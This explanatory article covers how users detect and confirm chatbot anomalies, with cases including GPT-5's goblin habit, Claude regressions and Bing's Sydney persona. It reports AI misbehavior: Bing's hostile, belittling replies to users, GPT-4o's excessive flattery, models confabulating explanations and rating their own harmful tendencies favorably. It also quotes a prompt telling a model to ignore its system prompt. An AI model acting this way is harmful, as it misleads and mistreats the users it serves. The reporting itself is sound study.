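# How user communities confirm anomalous behavior in AI models

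## How chatbots produce varying output, and what counts as a flaw

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large amounts of writing. Users sometimes see output that looks wrong and that they cannot explain, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or a goblin in a paragraph about software. Most of these sightings lead to no discovery, but some have exposed real faults, and in several cases users noticed the problem well before the developer understood it. The best-known examples are the glitch tokens of 2023 (strings of text that made OpenAI's models behave erratically), the hostile persona "Sydney" in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, two periods in 2025 and 2026 when Anthropic's Claude gave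 worse answers than usual, and the recurring goblins in the metaphors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

A fault in a chatbot is harder to confirm than one in a pocket calculator because the same question can produce a different answer each time, and nobody outside the company that built it sees the whole system.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol that the model handles as one unit. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and the reply grows in this way until a stop signal comes up. Usually the pick is random, weighted by the probabilities. This is sampling, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes it as the way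 Claude generates text. (A postmortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong and why.)

Suppose that a model has to continue the words "The cat sat on the", that only four tokens have any chance, and that one of them is strange:

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.814 | 1 |
| sofa | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0 |
| floor | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0 |
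| Thursday | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so they add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same, and "Thursday" comes up once in a hundred draws on average. If a million people send this prompt, about 10,000 of them will get "Thursday". The other 990,000 will see nothing odd and may well tell the 10,000 that they are imagining things, although everyone used the same model with the same settings. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities before dividing by the total, and "Thursday" comes up about once in 4,400 draws.

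A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so many services treat it by convention as an instruction to choose the most probable token every time, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, points out. This setting therefore hides rare oddities, and an oddity that persists at temperature 0 probably comes from the tokens the model ranks highest rather than from random sampling.

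Services often trim the list as well. According to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, the most popular method by far is top-p sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Anthropic gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical values for Claude. In the example, the probabilities of "mat", "sofa" and "floor" add up to exactly 0.99, so a top-p of 0.99 removes "Thursday", while a top-p of 0.999 keeps it.

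One unlucky draw can also spoil the text that follows it. Each word the model generates becomes part of the text it has to continue, so once it has generated "Thursday", a sentence about calendars is likely to follow.

A strange word may also appear because the probabilities used to choose it are wrong. On August 25, 2025, a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers caused Claude to occasionally give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, and a few people who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. None of them could have told from a single reply whether the cause was an error like this or an unlikely but normal random choice. Telling the two apart takes many replies, because they differ in how often the strange word appears.

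Users cannot turn down the randomness of many of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request that changes temperature or top-p from the default, and temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to omit both settings whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Moonshot AI fixes both settings for Kimi K2.6 on its own service. To find out how often such a model produces a strange word, users have to ask many times and count. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for download, on their own computer can also control the sampling.

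### The system around the model

Besides chance, differences in input can make a chatbot's output vary. Two people who type the same words into the same chatbot often send the model different input, because the model is only one part of the chatbot system.

The model itself consists of its weights, numbers set during training that stay fixed while people chat. Before the user's first message, the operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the user does not normally see. For example, OpenAI once let ChatGPT users pick a "Nerdy" personality from a menu. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that choice put a paragraph before the user's first message, and the paragraph began by telling the model it was "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

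The software that supplies a model's prompts, memory, tools and settings is called a harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. According to the document, this harness loads project instruction files into the conversation, along with up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions. It also inserts reminders, and Anthropic warns that these may be the source when Claude follows a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a credit line to a saved code change. A user who does not know this could easily mistake the credit line for a quirk of the model.

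Output can also vary with the server that handles a request. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which need separate tuning. In August 2025 an error sent some requests to the wrong group of servers. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, and one user could keep getting poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

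A hosted system can also change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. On March 26, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company shipped an update meant to save time when users resumed an idle session. A bug in the update made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of that session. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, then removed it four days later after finding that it had hurt code quality. Neither change affected outside programs that called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API). Users had been complaining about "Claude" for weeks by the time the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves were not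 to blame.

Companies announce some changes to their models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record, under November 3, that text from three Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden mark for recognizing machine-written text. One of the three, Opus 4.7, had already been on the market since April. An operator can also arrange for a second model to answer when the first refuses a request, so the name on the screen may not identify the model that wrote a given reply. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports from talks with developers that, to repair a fault, a company needs the version, the access route and the user's location as well as the model's name.

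### Ordinary error, anomaly, flaw

With so many sources of variation, users need to keep three kinds of bad output apart. The examples that follow are invented.

An ordinary error is a mistake of a kind and frequency that people already expect from chatbots. For example, a chatbot might say that a minor Victorian painter was born in 1841 when the right year is 1844. This is annoying and perhaps worth correcting, but nobody learns anything new about the model from it.

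An anomaly is output that neither the known kinds of error nor the input readily explains. For example, a chatbot asked to convert 40 euros into dollars might give the correct sum and then add, "The lighthouse closes on Tuesdays." A familiar kind of mistake can also be anomalous if it becomes much more common. The Claude complaints of 2025 and 2026 were mostly of this kind. Hardly any single bad answer was remarkable, and Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal user feedback.

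A flaw is an anomaly that people have shown to recur under stated conditions and to come from the model or the system around it. Suppose a dozen people with separate accounts, empty memories and no custom instructions each ask the euro question many times on the mobile app, and the lighthouse appears in about one reply in thirty but never appears on the website. That is enough to call it a flaw, even if nobody yet knows what causes it.

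Published definitions are often wider. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Their definition suits a reporting system that has to handle everything from security holes to harmful advice. The narrower sense is more useful for judging whether a strange output is real, because it specifies what someone has to show.

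### From sighting to acceptance

User communities move from the first strange reply to general agreement in six steps, and each of the first five adds something the evidence lacked.

1. Someone notices the output and judges that it is not an ordinary error. So far there is only one person's impression.
2. They record it: the exact prompt, the full reply, the date, the model and whatever settings they can see. Others can now examine the output itself instead of a recollection of it.
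3. They report it, in public or to the developer. People with other accounts and other habits can then come forward with sightings of their own, or with failures to see anything, which count as well.
4. Somebody reproduces it, that is, obtains the behavior again under stated conditions. Repeated attempts give an occurrence rate, the share of attempts in which the behavior appears. If the person doing this is someone else, with separate access, the reproduction is independent, and it makes a forged screenshot or a peculiarity of one user's computer a much less likely explanation.
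5. Somebody locates the cause, by changing one part of the system at a time or by looking at records that only the developer has. A good account of the cause also predicts where the behavior should be absent.
6. The community and the developer accept the flaw as real. This adds no new evidence. It means that people who have run no tests themselves now rely on those who have.

Real cases skip steps and return to earlier ones. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary users tested services such as Twitter's image-cropping software, often by checking and contradicting one another's examples in public. It identifies four phases in these audits: initiation, raising awareness, hypothesizing and testing, and remediation. Several audits ended before remediation. A fix is also weak evidence that a problem was confirmed, because developers may fix problems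 nobody has confirmed. In 2025, Anthropic suspected that one of its bugs had affected Claude Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug in that model after a long search, but removed the suspect code from it anyway.

Most of this work happens in places not designed for it. Screenshots tend to appear on X, Reddit and Discord, whose chat messages are hard to find later. Longer arguments take place on Hacker News, which is popular with programmers, and LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Developers also use GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. Its "issues" are numbered public threads that each deal with one problem and can hold data as well as discussion. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit that Stella Laurenzo published there during the Claude Code complaints, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Anthropic's later account did not confirm every claim in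 the audit, but the symptoms matched closely. The company credited the discovery of the faults to users who had sent feedback through the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

### Three claims in one complaint

A typical post, such as "Claude wrote nonsense again, they must be saving money," contains three claims: that the output occurred, that it recurs, and that a particular cause explains it. A faithful record is enough to show that the output occurred. Showing that it recurs takes repeated attempts under stated conditions. Showing what caused it takes a test that would have come out differently if the cause were something else. The claim about the cause can be false even when the other two are true.

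At the end of April 2026, a post on X prompted users to look for mentions of goblins in the output of OpenAI's models. The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reported about an hour of tests, with ten attempts per model and question. When asked to name a creature beginning with G in one word, GPT-5.2 answered "giraffe" five times and "goblin" five times, while GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. On an open question about fantasy and adventure, where a goblin would fit the subject, the five models tested mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 replies. The author reasoned that a habit acquired in training should have shown up in such tests, and leaned toward the view that programming personas sometimes brought it out.

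The counts were sound, but the conclusion about the cause was wrong. OpenAI, which had access to the training runs, traced the habit to a reward signal for the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy had produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions in them, and OpenAI had withdrawn it in March, before the LessWrong test. The habit had spread beyond that personality, but mostly into metaphors, which a model has little reason to use when answering one-word questions. Finding no goblins in a few short exchanges was therefore weak evidence about whether they recurred elsewhere, and even weaker evidence about the role of training.

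There is also evidence against the money-saving theory, though it is weaker. In its account of the 2025 faults, Anthropic confirmed users' suspicion that answers had got worse and blamed three bugs. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders have only the company's word for this.

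## Telling an anomaly from an ordinary error

The first person to see a strange reply has little evidence, often a single screenful of text. That isn't enough to show that the output comes from a flaw, but the person can think of the most ordinary explanation for it and check whether that explanation is correct.

### Signs that favor an anomaly

Failure at a trivial task is the easiest sign to notice. It often misleads, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for a language model. Chatbots have often miscounted the letters in words, for instance, and the reason is dull: the model reads tokens rather than letters. Trying the task on other material usually helps. A chatbot that miscounts letters in many words has the familiar weakness, whereas one that can repeat any word except one particular word has something odder. (The people who catalogued glitch tokens in 2023 drew a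 finer line of this sort, between "truly weird" tokens and "merely confused" ones.)

One conversation can contain both an ordinary error and an anomaly. In February 2023 a Reddit user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing. In the exchange, which Willison reproduced, Bing answered that the film was not out yet and would arrive on December 16, 2022, then confirmed that the date was February 12, 2023. The first mistake is easy to explain, since a model learns from text collected up to some date and keeps repeating what was true then. Failing to put two dates in order is stranger, but still a familiar kind of mistake. Old training text does not explain hostility, and Fortune (2023) quoted Bing replies from the same days that told a user to "Admit that you were wrong, and apologize for your behavior."

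Content unrelated to the question is a stronger sign of an anomaly than a wrong answer is. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how trained habits carry over from one setting to another, describes an extreme example produced on purpose. Researchers had a small open-weight model answer 10,000 ordinary requests as a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who always mentions a goblin, and kept the compliant answers as training material. In one, the model answers a question about the time in Perth with a reminder of "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

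A user who got that reply from a commercial chatbot would have good reason to be suspicious, but the cause might still be input the user had forgotten or never saw, such as a stored memory, a custom instruction, or an earlier remark. One commenter on *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, the LessWrong post about tests for the habit, reported goblins and tiny hats in every other reply of a chat with GPT-5.5, but had also given the model standing instructions to show a wry sense of humor and told it that the goblins were welcome. Users can check for this by asking again in a new chat with memory and custom instructions switched off. If the oddity disappears, the user's setup becomes a likely source, although a rare anomaly can easily fail to appear in a single retry.

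The same odd wording in unrelated chats is harder to judge. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By this definition, frequency alone doesn't make a word a tic, since technical terms have to recur and a long reply gives any word more chances to appear. When OpenAI searched its training data for creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most mentions of frogs fit their context. The fair comparison is with other text that serves the same purpose for the same kind of reader, because goblins, for example, are to be expected when someone uses a chatbot to write about folklore.

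A sudden change after an update is also evidence of an anomaly. In 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively approving of whatever users told it. The company's standard tests missed the change, as Wu and colleagues recount, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But people also look harder for oddities after an announced update, and they may give a new model new kinds of work. If the oddity also appears in chats from before the update, the update did not introduce it. The lack of an announcement doesn't settle whether the model changed, because a service can change while its name stays the same.

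### What users notice and what they miss

The everyday algorithm audits that Shen and colleagues studied often exposed harmful behavior that experts' formal checks had missed. The cases include Twitter's photo cropping, which users suspected of preferring white faces to Black ones, as well as image search, online ratings, machine translation, personalized advertising and image captioning.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues observed 23 users to find out how people do this. The participants first searched Google Images while thinking aloud, then kept a diary for two weeks, and some met in groups to discuss the reports. The diaries yielded 160 reports of possibly harmful behavior, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching.

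What the participants noticed and missed depended heavily on who they were. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" lacked larger bodies. An Indian participant saw that the results for "wedding" did not fit India. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Participants also disagreed about what the same observation meant. One or two pictures of an otherwise missing group convinced some people that the results were biased and others that they were not.

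Later research supports this. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) found that participants from marginalized gender or sexual-orientation groups were more likely to rate examples as severely harmful, but found no similar pattern for race. Stanford HAI describes a trial in which laypeople examined Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a comment is. The participants found the problems that experts already knew about and some that nobody had reported.

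Companies that recruit users as testers can lose this advantage. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. The practitioners found it hard to guide testers without passing on their own teams' blind spots. A majority vote among testers could also hide the bias they were meant to find. Similarly, if a strange output reported in a forum thread appears mainly in chats about cooking, the fact that twenty programmers have never seen it is weak evidence against the report.

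These studies mostly concern social bias, which people have a lifetime of experience with. Few people have a sense of how often a chatbot should mention goblins. Google Images also shows its results in a grid, which made trends and exceptions easier for participants to see. One participant spotted a wedding that did not look Western, and only then remarked that all the others did. A chatbot shows one answer at a time, so when a habit affects one answer in a thousand, the user has no other answers beside it to compare.

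### The goblins of GPT-5

OpenAI's models had a habit of this sort, mentioning goblins and gremlins, and some users noticed it early. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the blogger searched her own chats and found "gremlin" on November 23, 2024, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025. She had noticed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of gremlins before they drew public attention, but an anomaly is easy to miss when it looks like a feature, and she took them for a deliberate attempt to sound young and relatable.

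In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. These complaints about tone led the company to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

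A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many goblins, but no single user could notice it if the word was rare enough to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the word had appeared in one reply in 10,000 before the launch. Someone who reads 1,000 replies a month would have seen it about every ten months before the launch and about every three and a half months afterward. In a million replies, however, the count would go from about 100 to about 275, far too big a jump for chance. At the time, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

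In March 2026, some GPT-5.4 users could see the habit in their own conversations. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained of finding "goblin" in almost every conversation and quoted three examples from four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". pants2 linked to Reddit threads with the same complaint and asked readers to search their own histories. One reply suggested that the word was a compact metaphor for hidden complexity, like the engineers' "gremlins in the machine". Another guessed that it was a watermark. Both theories fitted what users could see but were wrong about the main cause.

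OpenAI investigated again and this time divided the mentions according to the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality's share of the goblins far exceeded its share of the responses:

| Personality | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response (overall average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 |
| All others | 97.5% | 33.3% | 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 |

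Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses (26.7 / 0.34). OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration did not yet show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and could have produced some of the mentions by itself.

The next piece of evidence came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used its programming assistant, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by creature words would have done so in roughly half. The creature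 answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the words alone raised the scores. This hardly affects the result, since training reinforces whatever appears in high-scoring answers.

The remaining third of the goblins appeared outside Nerdy and still needed explaining. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt goes from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, and the rate without it goes from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000, both have tripled. The habit has spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, though it is still 80 times as common with it.

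OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Some of the text that a model produces in training is reused as examples for further training, and a search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training. That wording is fair because a direct test would train the same model again without the reward, and OpenAI reported no such experiment. The reward also doesn't explain where the first gremlins came from, since it could only favor a word that the model already used occasionally.

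GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees saw Codex mentioning the creatures, the company added an instruction against it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Users discovered the line in late April, and it attracted more attention than the habit had. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes people who ran the model through OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI agents operate a computer, including one who had wondered why "my claw suddenly became a goblin". For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

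Users could see a good deal of this from outside OpenAI. They had their own chats, other people's complaints and the text of the Codex instruction, which was in a file on their computers. Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of AI models, had traffic from many users. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* quotes Arena's announcement of a plot of creature words across successive GPT models, which confirmed the phenomenon. Until OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, users could also have found its link to the creature words by asking the same questions with Nerdy on and off. A 78-fold difference should have shown up quickly. But only OpenAI could count goblins across all of ChatGPT, compare the scores the reward had given, and search the training examples.

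### Discoveries that the chatbot invented

Other users have made reports that were far more dramatic than the goblins but turned out to be false. In February 2023, readers sent the technology site Ars Technica several tips about people who believed they had found ways to read strangers' conversations with Bing, open secret Microsoft documents or free the chatbot from its restrictions. Jerz, in *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy*, quotes the site as calling all of these "elaborate hallucinations".

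Confabulation is the more precise word for a model's fluent inventions, which may include an invented account of itself. A language model continues text, so if a user asks for a confidential memo, the most likely continuation often looks like one. The tipsters had focused on how extraordinary the output's content was, but the error behind it was ordinary, because people already knew that chatbots made up documents.

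Made-up content is easiest to catch when someone has the original to compare it with. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, discussed one of her own posts with Bing, which listed examples it said came from the post. She replied that none of them were in it, and Bing ended the conversation. The people with the secret documents had no original to check, but they could have created one. Someone who thinks a chatbot reveals other people's chats can ask a friend to type an absurd sentence into their own chat, then look for that sentence in the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot produces only plausible small talk, it is probably making it up.

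Asking the model for an explanation invites the same problem. One participant in the Hacker News thread about goblins wrote, "Why don't you ask the model?" The model could only produce an explanation that sounded right, because nothing in the conversation recorded which answers a reward signal had favored months earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, attributes such confabulation to training for fluent, knowledgeable text rather than faithful reports about the model itself. It adds that a model may contradict its own explanation when someone words the question differently.

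A model's description of its own tendencies is mostly a description of chatbots in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their actual behavior. As predictions of a model's behavior, its own self-reports scored 0.24, while other models' reports about *themselves* scored 0.35. Asking a model about capable AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself, and the largest models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. When a behavior was harmful, models also rated themselves more favorably than they rated a generic agent.

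Asking a model about its own behavior may be especially unreliable when the behavior is new. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models trained to behave in particular ways began to report the behavior faithfully much later in training than they began to show it. A model could therefore have a habit for some time before it could describe it.

Some evidence does suggest that models can report accurately on themselves. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists studies in which models recognized their own writing and predicted their own behavior better than other models could, although some of the better results come from models trained for the purpose. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection,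 but not another model's account of how it had written a piece of creative text. Temperature leaves traces in the text a model has just produced, so the model can infer the setting from that text. A model's explanation of a strange output can still suggest a hypothesis to test, but its agreement with the user's theory should count as almost no evidence, especially if the user mentioned the theory first.

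### Dismissing too soon and believing too soon

Chatbots make so many mistakes that "it hallucinated" can seem to explain almost any report. When Fortune showed Microsoft the hostile Bing replies, a spokesperson said the company expected the system to "make mistakes" during the preview and that feedback would help improve it. That was true, but the spokesperson did not distinguish Bing's demands for an apology from ordinary errors, such as getting a film's date wrong.

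On November 23, 2022, while Microsoft was quietly testing its Bing chatbot in India and probably elsewhere, a user posted a conversation in a public support thread that was very similar to those that drew bad press in February 2023. Bing had written, "You are either desperate or delusional." The thread got little attention until after the bad press. Willison suspects that the relevant teams at Microsoft never saw the report because it was too incomprehensible for anyone to pass up the chain. This is a guess, but the risk is real, because the stranger an output is, the more a report of it looks like a prank or a muddle. Calling an output a hallucination does not explain why the same kind of error keeps recurring. Anyone who uses the label should also make a claim that others can check, namely that the model invents similar things at about the same rate when people ask about other subjects.

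Users can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a bias exists because they expected it. DeVos and colleagues saw some participants enter a search term expecting a certain bias, find little or no evidence of it, and still conclude that they had been right. Others changed their minds. One expected "cooks" and "cooking" to bring up mostly women, but acknowledged that the results did not.

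Once the goblin story had spread, everyone who tested for goblins knew what they were looking for, and some of their prompts strongly hinted at the answer. One prompt that *Goblin mode 24 hours later* repeated from X asked for a creature beginning with G, told the model to ignore its system prompt and added, "you know what to write". Another asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5 answered "gumption" every time and GPT-5.5 most often answered "garden". Anyone who tested only GPT-5.2 would have got an impressive result. But the original complaint was about unprompted mentions of goblins, which prompts like these cannot measure.

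Searching old chats, as the Hacker News post proposed, avoids leading the model but still biases the user, because the search shows every reply that mentions a goblin and none of the replies that don't. A count means little unless it is divided by the total number of replies. Even then, a thread of counts is a poor survey because people who found nothing have less reason to post. Wu and colleagues also point out that posts in a single thread share exposure and context, so ten confirmations there are weaker evidence than ten from people who had not read each other's posts.

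Their remedy for seeing patterns everywhere is to discover a pattern in one sample and test it in another. Suppose a user would find any of 2,000 words odd if it came up three times in one week, and each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%, so among 100,000 users, about 18,000 will have a mysterious word to report even if nothing is wrong with the model. But if the repetition was a coincidence, the word a user noticed has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up three times again the next week. Therefore, only chats after those in which a user first noticed a word can count as evidence of an anomaly.

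## Recording and reporting what was seen

A strange reply is easy to lose. Regenerating the answer may remove the original from the screen, closing a temporary chat usually discards it, and the company may change the system overnight. Users should save the evidence as soon as they notice it, before they retry the prompt or ask the chatbot to explain itself.

### What to save

Take the invented chatbot that converts 40 euros correctly and then adds, "The lighthouse closes on Tuesdays." A stranger who wants to check this has to rebuild the situation in which the sentence appeared, and the developer has to find the reply in its own records. Between them they need the following:

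| Save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, from the first message | Everything above the odd reply was part of the model's input, and a forgotten joke may explain it |
| The exact prompt, copied rather than retyped, and any attached files | Retyping loses invisible characters |
| Model name and version, and whether the user reached it by app, website, API or another company's product | Each route may add a different system prompt |
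| Date, time and time zone | The developer can match the reply to a server or an update |
| Visible settings, such as temperature, reasoning mode or a chosen personality | They change the probabilities or the way the software samples from them |
| Memory, custom instructions and project files, as they stood at the time | They enter the input unseen, and memory may change with the next chat |
| Tools the chatbot used, and what they returned | The odd sentence may come from a web page it had just read |
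| Conversation ID or request ID | The developer can look up its own copy |
| Number of attempts, including those in which nothing happened | Without it nobody can work out an occurrence rate |

Text copied from a web page or a PDF often contains invisible characters. A non-breaking space looks like an ordinary space, and a zero-width space takes up no room. Both can change how the text divides into tokens, so someone who retypes the prompt from a picture, leaving them out, may fail to reproduce the behavior. A plain text file keeps these characters, and Python's `ascii()` function makes them visible (a zero-width space appears as `\u200b`).

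The early part of a conversation may matter as much as the last message. In February 2023, Microsoft blamed Bing's hostility on very long sessions, which it said could confuse the underlying model, as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). A screenshot of only the last reply would not show how long the session was or whether the user had provoked the reply.

Users often cannot see which version of a model they are talking to, and once the company has fixed a fault, outsiders may be unable to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues list both among the reasons why reporting methods from ordinary software fit AI services badly. When the version is hidden, the time of the reply may be the only clue to it. If the reporter cannot see an item, "not visible" is a better entry than a blank, which could also mean that the reporter forgot to look. Security researchers who tried early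 versions of Longpre and colleagues' reporting form complained that it had no "unknown" option.

People most easily leave out their failed attempts. A developer could quickly reproduce a lighthouse that appeared in two of three tries, but not one that appeared in two of 500. If both users left out their failed attempts, their reports could show the same two pictures.

A report should also state what the user expected. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference where the organizers wrote deliberately lofty claims about a language model called OLMo in advance, and hackers looked for cases in which it fell short of them. Ordinary users seldom have such a document, but a short sentence like "I expected only the sum" shows the reader which part of the reply seemed strange.

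### Records that can be faked or lost

| Record | Ease of faking | Ease of losing | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Very easy | Low once people have copied it, though copies drift away from their source | Earlier messages, exact characters, hidden instructions |
| Screen recording | Easy with some preparation | Moderate, since the files are large | Hidden instructions, unless the user opens the settings on camera |
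| Share link | Hard to alter, easy to stage | High, since the user or the company can withdraw it | Memory, custom instructions, the system prompt |
| API log | Easy to edit, but the developer can check the request ID | High unless the user's program saves it | Whatever happens on the company's servers |
| Page in an independent archive | Hard | Low, though archives do remove pages | Anything that was not on the page |

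Anyone can use a desktop browser's developer tools to change the words on a page in seconds, and a screenshot will not reveal the edit. Reloading the page discards such edits because it fetches the text from the company's server again. A good recording therefore starts with a reload, then shows the conversation from the first message down, followed by the memory and custom-instruction settings. A determined forger could still get around this, but few people go to that trouble to fake a minor oddity.

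A share link is a web address where the chatbot company displays a copy of a conversation, so readers don't have to trust the user to have copied the text correctly. But a hoaxer can still fake odd behavior by using custom instructions to tell the model to mention lighthouses, for example, and then publishing the link. The shared copy may well leave those instructions out.

An API log can contain the complete input and settings that the user's program sent, so other people can send the same request themselves. This makes it the most useful record for reproducing the behavior. However, anyone can edit the file, so it gives people other than the developer little evidence that a particular reply occurred.

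Services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages. A copy shows that certain words were on a page by a certain day, but not that a chatbot wrote them. The date alone can still be valuable, as it was with Bing.

### The Bing report of November 2022

On November 23, 2022, a week before the launch of ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta opened a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Sydney was the code name of a chat feature that Microsoft had been testing in India, with earlier models, since late 2020. Gupta reported that the chatbot "became rude" after it was compared with Sophia, a humanoid robot, and pasted in its replies. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Its reply to an offer of feedback included the line "I am beyond your feedback", which Willison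 (2023) quotes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a Microsoft representative's reply to a user: "I'm not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely".

More transcripts followed. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes one dated December 5, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still the head of Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October. When shown a tweet by Musk as evidence, it called the tweet a hoax. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* mentions a second user, who claimed they had access from the second week of December to the first week of January and quoted the reply "You are human, and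 I am bot."

Microsoft launched the new Bing in early February 2023, and within days many more people were encountering the same hostility. On February 19 Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an information designer at Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's thread on the social network Mastodon. The AI researcher Gary Marcus heard of it through a tip on Twitter. Marcus recounts in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that he suspected a hoax until he traced the original to Microsoft's website. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

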